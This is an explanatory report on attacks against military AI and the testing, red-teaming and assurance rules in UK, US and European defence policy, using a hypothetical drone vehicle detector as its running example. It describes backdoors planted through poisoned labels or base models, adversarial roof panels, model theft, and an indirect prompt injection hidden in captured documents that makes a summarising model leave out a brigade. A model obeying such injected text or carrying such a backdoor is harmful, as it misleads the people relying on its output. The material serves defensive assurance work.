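# Red-team testing and runtime monitoring as evidence that defence AI withstands attack

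## Attacks on defence AI and the words used for testing it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, steer vehicles, sort intelligence reports and help draft plans. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers collect many examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers, or parameters, of a program called a model until its answers fit the examples. No one person has checked all the data the model depends on, and engineers cannot work out its behaviour by reading its parameters as a programmer reads code. Both facts give an enemy ways to attack the model that do not exist for ordinary software.

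The study of these weaknesses is called adversarial machine learning, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary for it. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, can change and knows. Its examples are civilian, such as road signs, spam filters and malware scanners. The attacks that matter most to a defence ministry are data poisoning, adversarial inputs and model theft. All three appear on the web page for *SABER*, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, is building a team to attack battlefield AI.

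### An example: the vehicle detector

A hypothetical small reconnaissance drone carries a camera and a vehicle detector. In each frame, the detector draws a box around anything it classifies as a vehicle and labels it as a tank, a lorry or a civilian car. An operator on the ground sees the boxes and decides what to do.

To build the detector, the supplier bought a base model that another company had trained on millions of general photographs. It then trained the model further on labelled aerial images, a step called fine-tuning. Before delivery, the supplier tested the detector on 2,000 images that it had held back from training, each showing one vehicle. The detector found 1,900 of the vehicles, or 95%.

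### The three attacks

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Crude poisoning lowers performance across the board and usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues note. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Suppose a worker at the firm that labels the drone's imagery is paid by the enemy to add pictures of tanks with a certain painted mark, each labelled as a lorry. The detector could then report tanks correctly for months, but mistake enemy tanks for lorries once the enemy painted the mark on them. Such an attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the scene in front of the camera.

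The supplier also worries that someone tampered with the base model before the sale. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning, and they cite research in which backdoors planted in a pre-trained model survived the buyer's fine-tuning. The detector could therefore contain a backdoor even if the aerial images used to fine-tune it were clean.

An attacker makes an adversarial input by altering what a finished model has to classify, without changing the model itself. An enemy crew might fix a printed panel to the roof of a tank so that a detector fails to detect the tank, though a person would see it at once in the same image. Researchers have used black and white stickers to make classifiers misread road signs. Object detectors are harder to attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because the attack has to work across many candidate boxes at different scales and survive changes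 of distance, angle and light. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In one civil case that the taxonomy describes, researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images, without any sophisticated optimisation.

In model theft, an opponent obtains a copy of the model. If a drone comes down behind enemy lines, the opponent can copy the parameters from its memory. An opponent with access to a working detector can also feed it many images, record its outputs and train a copy on the results. This copy will not have the same parameters as the original, but it can do the job about as well. Theft is often a step towards another attack, because the opponent can study the copy at leisure and use it to prepare adversarial inputs against the original.

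Other publications use different names for the same things. For instance, the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) uses the term "oracle attacks" for what NIST calls "model extraction".

| Attack | Stage | Terms in Vassilev and colleagues | Terms of the European Defence Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Poisoning; a backdoor is also a trojan | Poisoning or causative attack |
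| Adversarial input | Use | Evasion, adversarial example; prompt injection for language models | Evasion or explorative attack |
| Model theft | Loss of the model, usually once it is in use | Model extraction, under "privacy compromise" | Oracle attack, which also covers recovery of training data |

The NIST term is narrower than "model theft". It covers attacks that work out a model's parameters from its answers, or from physical traces such as the electromagnetic signals of the chip it runs on. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers around a model to conventional cybersecurity, though a ministry whose detector is stolen that way suffers the same damage.

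According to DARPA, researchers have tested these attacks mostly under conditions far more controlled than those on a battlefield, and the risk to fielded systems remains largely unknown.

### The same attacks on language models

Language models that help staff with planning and intelligence face all three attacks in other forms. Developers train them on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant material. The trigger for a backdoor can be a word or phrase.

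Against a language model, adversarial input can take the form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model will read. The model receives its own instructions and the material it reads as text through one channel, and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, an intelligence cell might use a model to summarise captured documents, one of which contains a line, invisible on the printed page, telling any model that reads it to leave a certain brigade out of the summary. Vassilev and colleagues report demonstrations in which injected text produced false summaries and suppressed sources. They call this form indirect because the attacker never interacts with the system, and its legitimate user is often the victim. Prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that software lets it act through tools such as a browser or a code interpreter,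 because an injected instruction can then lead to an action as well as a wrong sentence.

Theft also takes different forms with language models. Researchers have recovered one layer of the parameters of commercial models using only queries. An attacker may also try to steal the developer's standing instructions to the model, which can contain considerable expertise, or the documents the model can access.

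### Why a high test score says little about attack

On the face of it, 95% on 2,000 images is strong evidence. It is evidence about how the detector does on average, over images collected in the same way as those 2,000. Call the conditions in the test set c (open road, tree cover, netting and so on). If a share w_c of the images falls under condition c, and the detector finds a share a_c of the vehicles there, then

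accuracy = Σ w_c × a_c

The people who collected the images set the weights w_c, but in the field the opponent can influence them. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 images show vehicles under one kind of netting, and the detector misses all 20. It misses 80 of the other 1,980, so it still scores 95%. If an opponent discovers the weakness and puts that netting on every vehicle, the weight on that condition rises to 1 and the detection rate falls to zero, even though the detector has not changed.

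The average is also misleading for groups of vehicles. If misses were independent, a column of five would go entirely undetected with probability 0.05⁵, or about once in 3.2 million passes, but it would go undetected every time if each vehicle were under one of those nets.

Inputs crafted by an attacker are a worse problem because they may resemble nothing in the test set. Vassilev and colleagues equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance, and they report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on robustness. A high accuracy score is therefore not even a rough proxy for robustness. It also gives almost no information about whether a detector has a backdoor. The trigger must be rare in normal operation to be useful to the attacker, so a sampled test set will very probably not contain it, and the detector will score 95% with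 or without the backdoor. The score has no bearing on whether the system is vulnerable to theft.

The supplier's test may overstate the detector's accuracy even in peacetime. The European Defence Agency's working group warns that test data gathered in the same way as the training data can lead to an overestimate of accuracy. If the supplier's 2,000 test images came from the same few flights as its training images, many of them would closely resemble images the detector had trained on.

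### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much access the attacker, or a tester standing in for the attacker, has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the full model, including its structure and parameters, and, in the NIST definition, its training data. With black-box access, the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the model's structure but not its parameters.

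Vassilev and colleagues report black-box methods that fool image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks also transfer, meaning that an attacker can prepare an adversarial input on a substitute model and use it, often successfully, on the real one. If the drone's detector is built on a base model that anyone can download, the opponent already has a similar model on which to prepare attacks.

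NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. But if an aircraft crashes in enemy territory, an opponent who had only black-box access to its AI can gain white-box access. Laboratory demonstrations can also overstate the threat. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most of them gave researchers complete control of the data and a view of the model's inner workings, so an attack that succeeds in the laboratory may not work in operations.

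Some attackers also know which defences the system has and design attacks to get around them, which researchers call adaptive attacks. An attacker may know exactly how a detector works but have no access to its training data. A threat model states who may attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. The claim that a detector resisted attack has no definite meaning without a threat model.

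### The operational design domain

Claims about performance also need limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system has been shown to perform acceptably. The UK Ministry of Defence directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses the term in the same way. The drone's ODD might be daylight, 100 to 400 metres above the ground, over temperate farmland without snow.

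Civil aviation also uses the term. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), written for developers who face the European regulator's planned rules, separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of its machine-learning part. The distinction is useful for the drone, which may fly well at night even though nobody has evidence of how well its detector works in the dark.

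An enemy can push the detector out of its ODD, for example with smoke, but can also attack it inside the ODD. A tank with a printed panel on its roof, at noon, in farmland, 200 metres below the camera, meets every condition on the list. Keeping the drone inside its ODD guards against unfamiliar surroundings but gives much less protection against a deliberate opponent.

### Testing, red-teaming, monitoring and assurance

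People tend to blur the different words for checking a system. Ordinary testing means running the detector on sampled images and counting the errors. Verification means comparing the system with its written requirements, and validation means comparing it with what its users need. In the engineers' shorthand that the UK Ministry of Defence repeats, verification is checking that we built it right, and validation is checking that we built the right thing. The drone could pass verification at 95% and fail validation because its operators mostly search woodland, which the requirements never mentioned. Neither check involves an opponent unless the requirements or the users' needs include one.

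In conventional penetration testing, specialists try, with the owner's permission, to break into the computers, networks and software around the model. For the drone, these include the ground station, the radio link and the server that sends out updates. The specialists may well find that an outsider could copy the model file. Even if they find no weaknesses, a printed panel might still fool the detector, because that attack requires no password or software bug.

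AI red-teaming extends the attack to the model. NIST has two definitions of the practice. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. The definition that DARPA cites comes from security work and is stricter: a red team is a group with authority to emulate a potential adversary. A defence buyer needs the second sense because it requires a particular enemy with particular aims and means, whereas the first would let a supplier call almost any organised search for faults "red-teaming". A red team may also combine methods, for instance by stealing the model and then preparing adversarial inputs on the copy. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, singled out such combinations as not yet fully explored.

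A red-team result describes how one version of a system handled the attacks known at the time. Runtime monitoring automatically checks the system's inputs, outputs and surroundings while it is in use. Software on the drone might check that light and altitude stay within the ODD, and raise an alarm if detections drop sharply over an area where other sources report traffic. If the monitor raises no alarm, there may be no attack, or there may be one that it cannot detect.

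Assurance is confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets its requirements. No single test is enough to justify that confidence. Someone has to argue from the results to that conclusion, and an assurance case is that argument in writing. In some branches of engineering, the argument can rest largely on a mathematical proof. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no such general proof of security, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. A supplier who wants to show that the vehicle detector withstands attack therefore has to build the case largely from records of where the data and base model came from, test and red-team results, and a plan for monitoring the system in service.

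## What the UK Ministry of Defence asks suppliers to show

A supplier that wants to sell the vehicle detector to the British armed forces has to start with JSP 936. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote this directive for its own staff, including researchers, project teams, trials units and the system's users, and it applies to suppliers through their contracts. Staff who buy AI from outside must have the same confidence in it as in AI built within the ministry, and must make the supplier demonstrate its competence. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) gave the requirement for equal confidence as ministry policy in *Defence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about testing requirements for private AI contracts. Many paragraphs of the directive do not specify who has to do the work, so the contract has to assign each of these tasks to the project team or the supplier.

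In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice, which staff ought to follow as far as circumstances allow. A project that cannot comply with a "must" may tailor the requirement, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk.

The detector is in scope, since the ministry's first example is software that finds and identifies objects in surveillance imagery. The amount of evidence it needs depends on what could go wrong. The ministry rates the ethical risk of each use of AI at one of five levels, from minor to critical, and the rating determines who approves it. One branch of the ministry can approve a minor or moderate risk, while a severe or critical one goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top official, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

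### The requirements that bear on attack

| Subject | Compulsory ("must") | Recommended ("should") | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Record and assure the origin of all data, from collection to use; keep it under configuration control; hold separate training, test and verification sets | Collect verification data separately where possible, with cases at and beyond the edge of the ODD | 158–162, 202 |
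| Testing | Demonstrate the AI across the ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases; demonstrate safe behaviour outside it; retest old and new behaviour after an update | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient, such as how much of the ODD it covered | 170–173 |
| Security | Analyse conventional attacks, poisoning and misleading inputs; tell the risk owner about known vulnerabilities that remain | Include supply chains and the development environment; leave an attacker as few openings as practicable | 79–81, 195–197 |
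| Use | Monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions | 179–180 |
| Suppliers | Demonstrate competence; argue why third-party software has not undermined confidence | Settle access to data, algorithms and models for the life of the system | 198–203 |
| Adversarial action | Assure behaviour where the AI may reasonably be expected to leave its ODD | Match the confidence sought to the risk | 209 |

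The data requirements are among the strictest. For the drone, the supplier would have to trace every aerial image from the flight that took it, through the labelling firm, to the training run. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires configuration control, which means that nobody can change the data without leaving a record, for everything that influences the model's output, including the labels. One reason it gives for these records is to protect against vulnerabilities introduced by an adversary. The records would expose someone who altered the images after delivery. They would do less against the bribed worker at the labelling firm, whose false labels would be recorded as ordinary work, but they would still show which images that worker had handled.

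The base model is harder to document because the supplier may have no records for the photographs used to train it. Read literally, paragraph 202 covers those photographs, since it applies to all the data used to train the AI, including data from third parties. A supplier without records must give what the ministry calls "compelling arguments" that the bought-in part has not undermined confidence in the whole. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner, who is the person in the ministry who answers for the risk, must also be satisfied that enough is known about the model's weaknesses. If the evidence falls short, the ministry's team may have to set up extra checks of its own.

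The supplier has to test the detector near the limits of 100 and 400 metres and in the last usable daylight. A set of 2,000 images taken at noon from 200 metres is not enough. The supplier also has to show what happens over snow, where the detector was never meant to work. Safe behaviour there might be a warning to the operator that the boxes are no longer reliable. After every retraining, the supplier has to check that the detector still does what it did before and that it does what the update was meant to add.

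All of this concerns operating conditions more than attackers. Even "robust" in JSP 936 means handling inputs outside the intended design and responding appropriately, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use it for worst-case performance. In paragraph 209, on AI that strays outside its ODD, the ministry notes that in defence an adversary may be the cause. Project teams must then consider whether the system should stop safely or keep operating.

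The printed panel works inside the ODD, so paragraph 197, on inputs that mislead the AI, applies instead. That paragraph requires an analysis, so a supplier could describe such panels in its security analysis, propose a countermeasure, test the detector across the whole ODD and beyond it, and deliver it without anyone testing it against a panel. One of the ministry's five ethical principles is that AI must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and the project must put in guards that give appropriate confidence in the AI's security. A demanding risk owner could cite either requirement to insist on an attack test, but no paragraph makes one compulsory.

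Model theft does not appear by name. The nearest provisions are a general reference to confidentiality and a rule that a model built from classified data must carry at least the same classification. A supplier whose drone may come down behind enemy lines would have to raise model theft itself or wait for the customer to do so.

### What the directive leaves open

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence sets no robustness threshold or red-teaming method, and it declines to provide a scale of dependability. If a red team used printed panels to cut a detector's detection rate from 95% to 60%, the policy would give no figure to compare with the 60%. The ministry says AI varies too much in technology and use for one prescription to fit. A threshold suited to a drone, for example, would make little sense for a personnel chatbot. Confidence in a system must match the reliance that users will place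 on it, and risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate.

The ministry does offer one point of comparison, which is the person or older system that the AI replaces. The supplier may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier. This argument works reasonably well for ordinary errors but poorly for attacks such as the printed panel, which would not fool a soldier. To compare the two fairly, the supplier would have to measure how both perform under attack.

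The cover note says the directive is in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement are to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty in applying them. Their abstract, reproduced in part in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, lists the adequacy of evidence and argument first.

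A supplier must also check which texts apply. Version 1.1 of Part 1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The contract should name the edition it relies on. Part 2 contains the guidance, including a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. It is not available to the general public, and outsiders who need it should ask their contact at the ministry or at Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page for project teams made with Dstl.

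### The AI Practitioner's Handbook

The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's unit for speeding up the use of AI, published the AI Practitioner's Handbook in 2026 to turn the directive into working documents. The lawyer Tom Whittaker summarises it for suppliers in *AI and Defence*. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. Teams keep it up to date so that auditors have a record to follow and later teams can judge whether they can reuse the model. Because a model card gives too narrow a view, the Handbook adds data cards and system cards. The system card is meant to be the "single source of truth" about system-wide risks and the system's operating environment. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, had already built an assurance framework for UK national security around a system card template.

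For the drone, the model card might record the 95% score, the failures under netting, and the result of any test with printed panels. The data card could list the flights and the labelling firm. The risk that an enemy recovers the model from a crashed aircraft belongs on the system card, since it depends on the drone's memory and where it flies. An evaluator who received only the model card would have no reason to ask about this risk.

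The Handbook treats assurance as a cycle. It maps the recommended activities, the evidence each one needs, and the people a team should take problems to, with templates and checklists for stages from the start of the project to monitoring in service. Those people include the Responsible AI Senior Officers. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the department's component organisations nominated one after JSP 936 came out. As Whittaker points out, the ministry does not expect suppliers to appoint an equivalent, though many have someone in a similar role who will have to deal with these officers. The cycle matters particularly for attacks because a new way of hiding vehicles can make last year's evidence out of date even if neither the model nor the drone has changed.

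*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the Defence AI Centre's model card as in use across UK defence, but treats the centre's minimum assurance standards for each risk level as still unpublished. Suppliers can therefore use the card to record how a system performed under attack, but they have no published minimum to judge the result against.

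### The AI Model Arena

Cards depend largely on what suppliers report about their own products, while the AI Model Arena lets the ministry run tests itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, describes a platform built with the British company Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It grew out of work for the Royal Navy in which the ministry first ran independent side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers.

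*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025) describes the procedure from Advai's side. Advai and the customer choose a task, such as detecting objects, and design tests for it. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and every model goes through the same tests. Reliability means consistent behaviour under normal conditions, robustness under edge conditions, and security under adversarial ones. The results appear on a dashboard with live leaderboards. Fawcett says the procedure can handle up to 20 times as many models as a conventional pilot project, in half the time and for less money, but gives no data for the comparison, and Advai has an interest in a favourable result.

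The security score is the first official British measure in this account that involves an adversary. By Fawcett's definition, it concerns how a finished model behaves, so it suits testing against adversarial inputs. The definition does not cover theft, and testers who receive only a trained model cannot tell where its data came from and would probably miss a backdoor. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Fawcett's article specifies the attacks, the testers' access level or a pass mark. Without these details, a leaderboard can show that one detector resisted a set of attacks better than another, but not that either would resist an enemy.

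The ministry intends the Arena as a first sift. Models that do well go forward to procurement teams and are tested more comprehensively before deployment. The same announcement says that automated evaluation will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques", but much faster. It is safer for a buyer to treat the Arena as a first sift. Suppliers also get feedback to help them improve their models. This is useful, but it could help them train models to do well on the Arena's tests, a problem Fawcett acknowledges with traditional benchmarks. Varied scenarios reduce that risk, as long as the ministry withholds some of them from suppliers.

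The ministry met its target of having the Arena running by March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Later that year, CSIS described it as a working pilot that was not yet permanent and still lacked a forward plan for suppliers and a set process for using its results in monitoring after deployment.

By September the ministry was using it to choose suppliers for a system close to the drone in the example. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited companies to compete to provide object detection for swarms of autonomous drones over land. The first stage was to run from 16 September to 11 October. Companies that got through would spend just over two weeks working with military users on more representative data, and a third stage would follow in early 2027. The notice calls for strong performance on a military object detection task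 and does not mention robustness, security or attack. The ministry planned a separate briefing on its evaluation method, so the tests may have included attacks.

### Speed and compulsory testing

The swarm competition is part of a wider effort to buy AI faster. In April 2026 the ministry opened a new procurement route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products that, according to CSIS, is meant to take three months. The ministry previously took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. That average includes ships and aircraft, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but the change for an AI supplier is still large.

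Two months later, the defence secretary, the chief of the defence staff and other leaders set out the reasons in a letter to everyone in defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). Drawing on Ukraine's experience, they argue that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage. A new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which sponsors the swarm competition, is to bring AI into intelligence, planning, operations in contested environments, and drone swarms. The leaders also want the most advanced commercial models available at every classification level as soon as possible.

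Under one action in the letter, the ministry will work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, to "explore the development" of ways to evaluate rapidly "any model, from any supplier for any task". If that succeeded, the ministry would rely less on suppliers' own results. However, the ministry plans only to explore the idea, sets no date and does not mention attacks. Covering "any task" would also be difficult, because a test for a language model that summarises documents has little in common with one for a detector on a drone.

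*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry's approach and argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. In reply to the October 2025 parliamentary question about the merits of testing requirements in contracts, Pollard pointed to JSP 936 and the use of independent assurance firms. Cooke's proposals for CSIS are the most specific. Cooke wants the Defence AI Centre to publish minimum thresholds of assurance for each of the five risk levels. Contracts on the fast route would require evidence at each stage, in proportion to the risk, and would include money for monitoring and retraining. The ministry could also hire testing firms directly, separately from the company whose system they test.

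Staff must already obtain a demonstration of the AI across its ODD, so testing is in one sense compulsory. The disagreement is over whether the ministry should also set a minimum result and write it into contracts, so that rushed projects cannot argue their way out of it. An attack test would be an obvious candidate for such a minimum, because JSP 936 requires only the analysis and not a test.

Fixed thresholds have two drawbacks. First, the five ratings measure ethical risk, which is a poor guide to how much an enemy would gain from attacking a system or how easily it could do so. A model that forecasts demand for spare parts might receive a modest rating and still be a tempting target, so the rating would need a threat model alongside it. Second, a published threshold could become outdated as attacks improve, or suppliers could meet it and then do no more. Cooke proposes to address this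 by revising the thresholds as the assurance framework develops.

Faster approval can also improve security, because a ministry that takes years to approve an update leaves a known weakness in the field for years. CSIS cites a warning from the European Defence Agency that defence AI needs updates too often to repeat the full approval process each time. It proposes a shorter route for routine changes, such as retraining on fresh operational data from the same kind of environment. For the vehicle detector, though, that data would include scenes arranged by the enemy, who could use them to poison the model. Updates that engineers consider routine may therefore need a closer check by a security team.

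If the three months run to the award of the contract, as the comparison with the old average suggests, the ministry could sign quickly and still make acceptance depend on a later attack test. It would have to write that condition into the contract before signing, when it has the most leverage. It would also need the right to examine the model. CSIS notes that the ministry's standard contract terms were developed around patents, designs and technical documents and do not properly cover training data or a model's parameters. Under those terms, a supplier might offer only black-box access, and the ministry would then learn little about what an enemy could do with a captured drone.

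Independent testers would need the same rights, and there may not be enough of them. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the civil plan for building up the assurance industry. GOV.UK now labels it as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so suppliers cannot assume that the plan still applies. The ministry's own staff are also short of expertise. CSIS cites a 2025 House of Commons Defence Committee inquiry, which found that AI specialists had limited influence on procurement decisions. The ministry would gain little from making attack tests compulsory if none of its staff could tell a serious attack from a token one.

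## What the United States, European countries and Australia ask for

A supplier that offers the vehicle detector to the Pentagon faces at least one requirement that is not in JSP 936. An American manual requires certain tests to include attacks on the AI itself. The rest of the American position is harder to establish because it is spread across a statute, a contractor security scheme and several manuals, and parts of it were unfinished or on hold in 2026. European and Australian documents cover many of the same topics, mostly as advice.

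The US Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The newest manuals use the new name, while statutes keep the old one.

### The defence act for fiscal year 2026

Each year Congress passes an act, the NDAA, that authorises defence spending and gives the Pentagon instructions. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security of its AI.

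The policy has to cover a list of threats, most of which seem to come from concerns about commercial language models. The list includes prompt injection, model extraction, data leakage, tampering, supply chain attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It also includes "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that the code runs when a user loads the file. The list does not include a printed panel on a tank roof, but it is not exhaustive. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI against corruption and manipulation, and the Pentagon could read that requirement as covering the panel.

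Section 1512 also requires a review of the Pentagon's existing practice, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also examine whether commercial tools for protecting AI while it runs would suit the Pentagon.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys and told the department to write the framework's best practices into contract rules. The framework must cover data poisoning in the supply chain, adversarial tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department. The protected technology is defined broadly and, for the drone, includes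 the detector's parameters, its source code, the aerial images, the training methods and the software used to evaluate the detector.

The labelling firm has a contract with the supplier and probably none with the Pentagon, so as the definition is worded, the rules would not bind it directly. The section's provision on insider threats concerns the Pentagon's own workforce, which does not include the bribed worker in the earlier example. The supplier would have to write the duties into its own contract with the firm.

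Congress wanted the security requirements to be proportionate. The strictest, close to those for national security systems, apply to the most capable AI, which the best-equipped attackers are most likely to want. A small vehicle detector would presumably face lighter requirements. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so a supplier that finds a proposed rule too burdensome has a statutory argument against it.

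Public sources do not make clear which of these documents had appeared by December 2026. The framework itself has no deadline, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Congress asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, in the Washington Examiner, noted that this date had passed but did not establish whether the update had arrived. In August, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, also in the Washington Examiner, said the section 1512 report was due in three weeks. Reports to congressional committees often stay out of public view, so the lack of public news since August is weak evidence that they were not delivered. A supplier bidding in December 2026 should ask the contracting officer which AI security policy applies, and should not assume that a finished framework exists.

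According to the Congressional Research Service, the same act also bans acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. If the drone's supplier had fine-tuned a Chinese base model, it would need to find out whether the ban applies to its detector. Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. Section 1507 stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless it first sends Congress a certification. Those teams include some of the people who would do the testing, but the section does not tell them to attack AI.

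### CMMC and the route into contracts

Congress told the Pentagon to build the section 1513 framework on existing schemes where it could, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks that contractors protect sensitive government data on their own computers. In its first phase, contractors assess themselves. The second phase was to bring in outside assessors from 10 November 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026).

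The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026 and set up a task force to review the whole scheme. The Department of War (2026) cites the suspension as one of the grounds for its revised contract rules. Critics had complained that CMMC cost small and medium-sized firms too much. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, according to its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who said over half favoured the pause and some reform. The assessment companies, which lose business from the pause, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies agreed that the department still had to resolve this.

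Section 1513 still stands despite the suspension. Congress asked for the link to CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible", and it ordered the change to contract rules separately. For now, the suspension removes the outside assessor. During the pause, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments, both against a NIST standard for protecting information. If it added AI requirements to CMMC during the pause, the drone's supplier would usually certify the security of its own training images and model files.

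Even with outside assessors, CMMC would be incomplete, because it checks the supplier's computers and does not cover a crashed drone or a printed panel. Davies also criticised CMMC for checking contractors at one point in time, although security changes constantly. Her criticism applies at least as strongly to a model that the supplier retrains every few months.

Suppliers may wait years for the replacement. According to Crowell & Moring, CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and reached its final form in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI framework would reach contracts in about 2031.

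### What the test manuals require

The Pentagon tests a system in two broad stages. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system and can fix the problems testers find. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions. Each stage has a manual relevant to AI. Both manuals set requirements for the department's own staff, who must then obtain what they need from suppliers by contract.

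The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, contains the stronger provision on attacks. Live fire testing examines whether a system can survive enemy action and whether its weapons have the intended effect. For AI, these tests "must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Testers must also consider the extra openings that the data, the model and the sensors give an attacker. A team testing the drone under this provision would have to try some form of evasion, because an analysis of printed panels would not be enough.

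The manual's glossary defines "evasion" as deliberately deceiving an AI system, which plainly covers the panel, and "interrogation" as querying a system to obtain information. A reader who knows NIST's vocabulary would expect "extraction" to mean copying a model, but the glossary defines it as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes a use of AI more than an attack on it. The context suggests that the drafters meant model theft, but a supplier could take the glossary literally and argue that it wasn't asked to test for that. The test plan should specify which meaning it uses.

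This manual also requires the programme manager, who runs the purchase, to make sure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. The test organisations are to work with the programme manager on contract terms that would give them the model's structure, trained parameters and training settings. Together, these amount to white-box access, which the British testers described earlier may have to negotiate for under contracts that do not properly cover it.

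Under the Department of Defense manual, developers and testers share a test dataset so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers also keep an independent dataset that they do not show to developers. It has no examples in common with the other datasets and should contain unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs as well as ordinary ones. The supplier's 2,000 aerial images would at best serve as the shared set. If the detector scored high on them but much lower on the independent set, that would suggest it had learned patterns specific to those flights.

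The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system after delivery, and the programme manager must define which changes trigger new tests. Test organisations must support measures such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the model.

The manual has two large gaps. Like JSP 936, it gives no pass mark for resistance to attack. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward). The Pentagon intends to extend the manual once test procedures for these methods mature. For now, its compulsory poisoning and evasion tests would apply to the drone's detector but not to a language model that summarises captured documents.

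The newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), is broader but weaker on AI. In force since 25 February 2026, it requires cyber testing of every system before each decision to authorise its use, including prototypes and systems already in service that have changed. The tests combine cooperative methods, in which the defenders help, with adversarial ones based on current intelligence about real attackers. The testers must be independent of the developers and may not leave out a component, or change the plan, because they know the component will fail.

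Suppliers will feel the effect of this manual mainly through its list of contract terms. The team that plans the cyber tests works with the contracting officer to include:

- government observers at the supplier's own cyber tests;
- physical access to the supplier's premises and development systems;
- delivery of test reports, design information and data about the supply chain;
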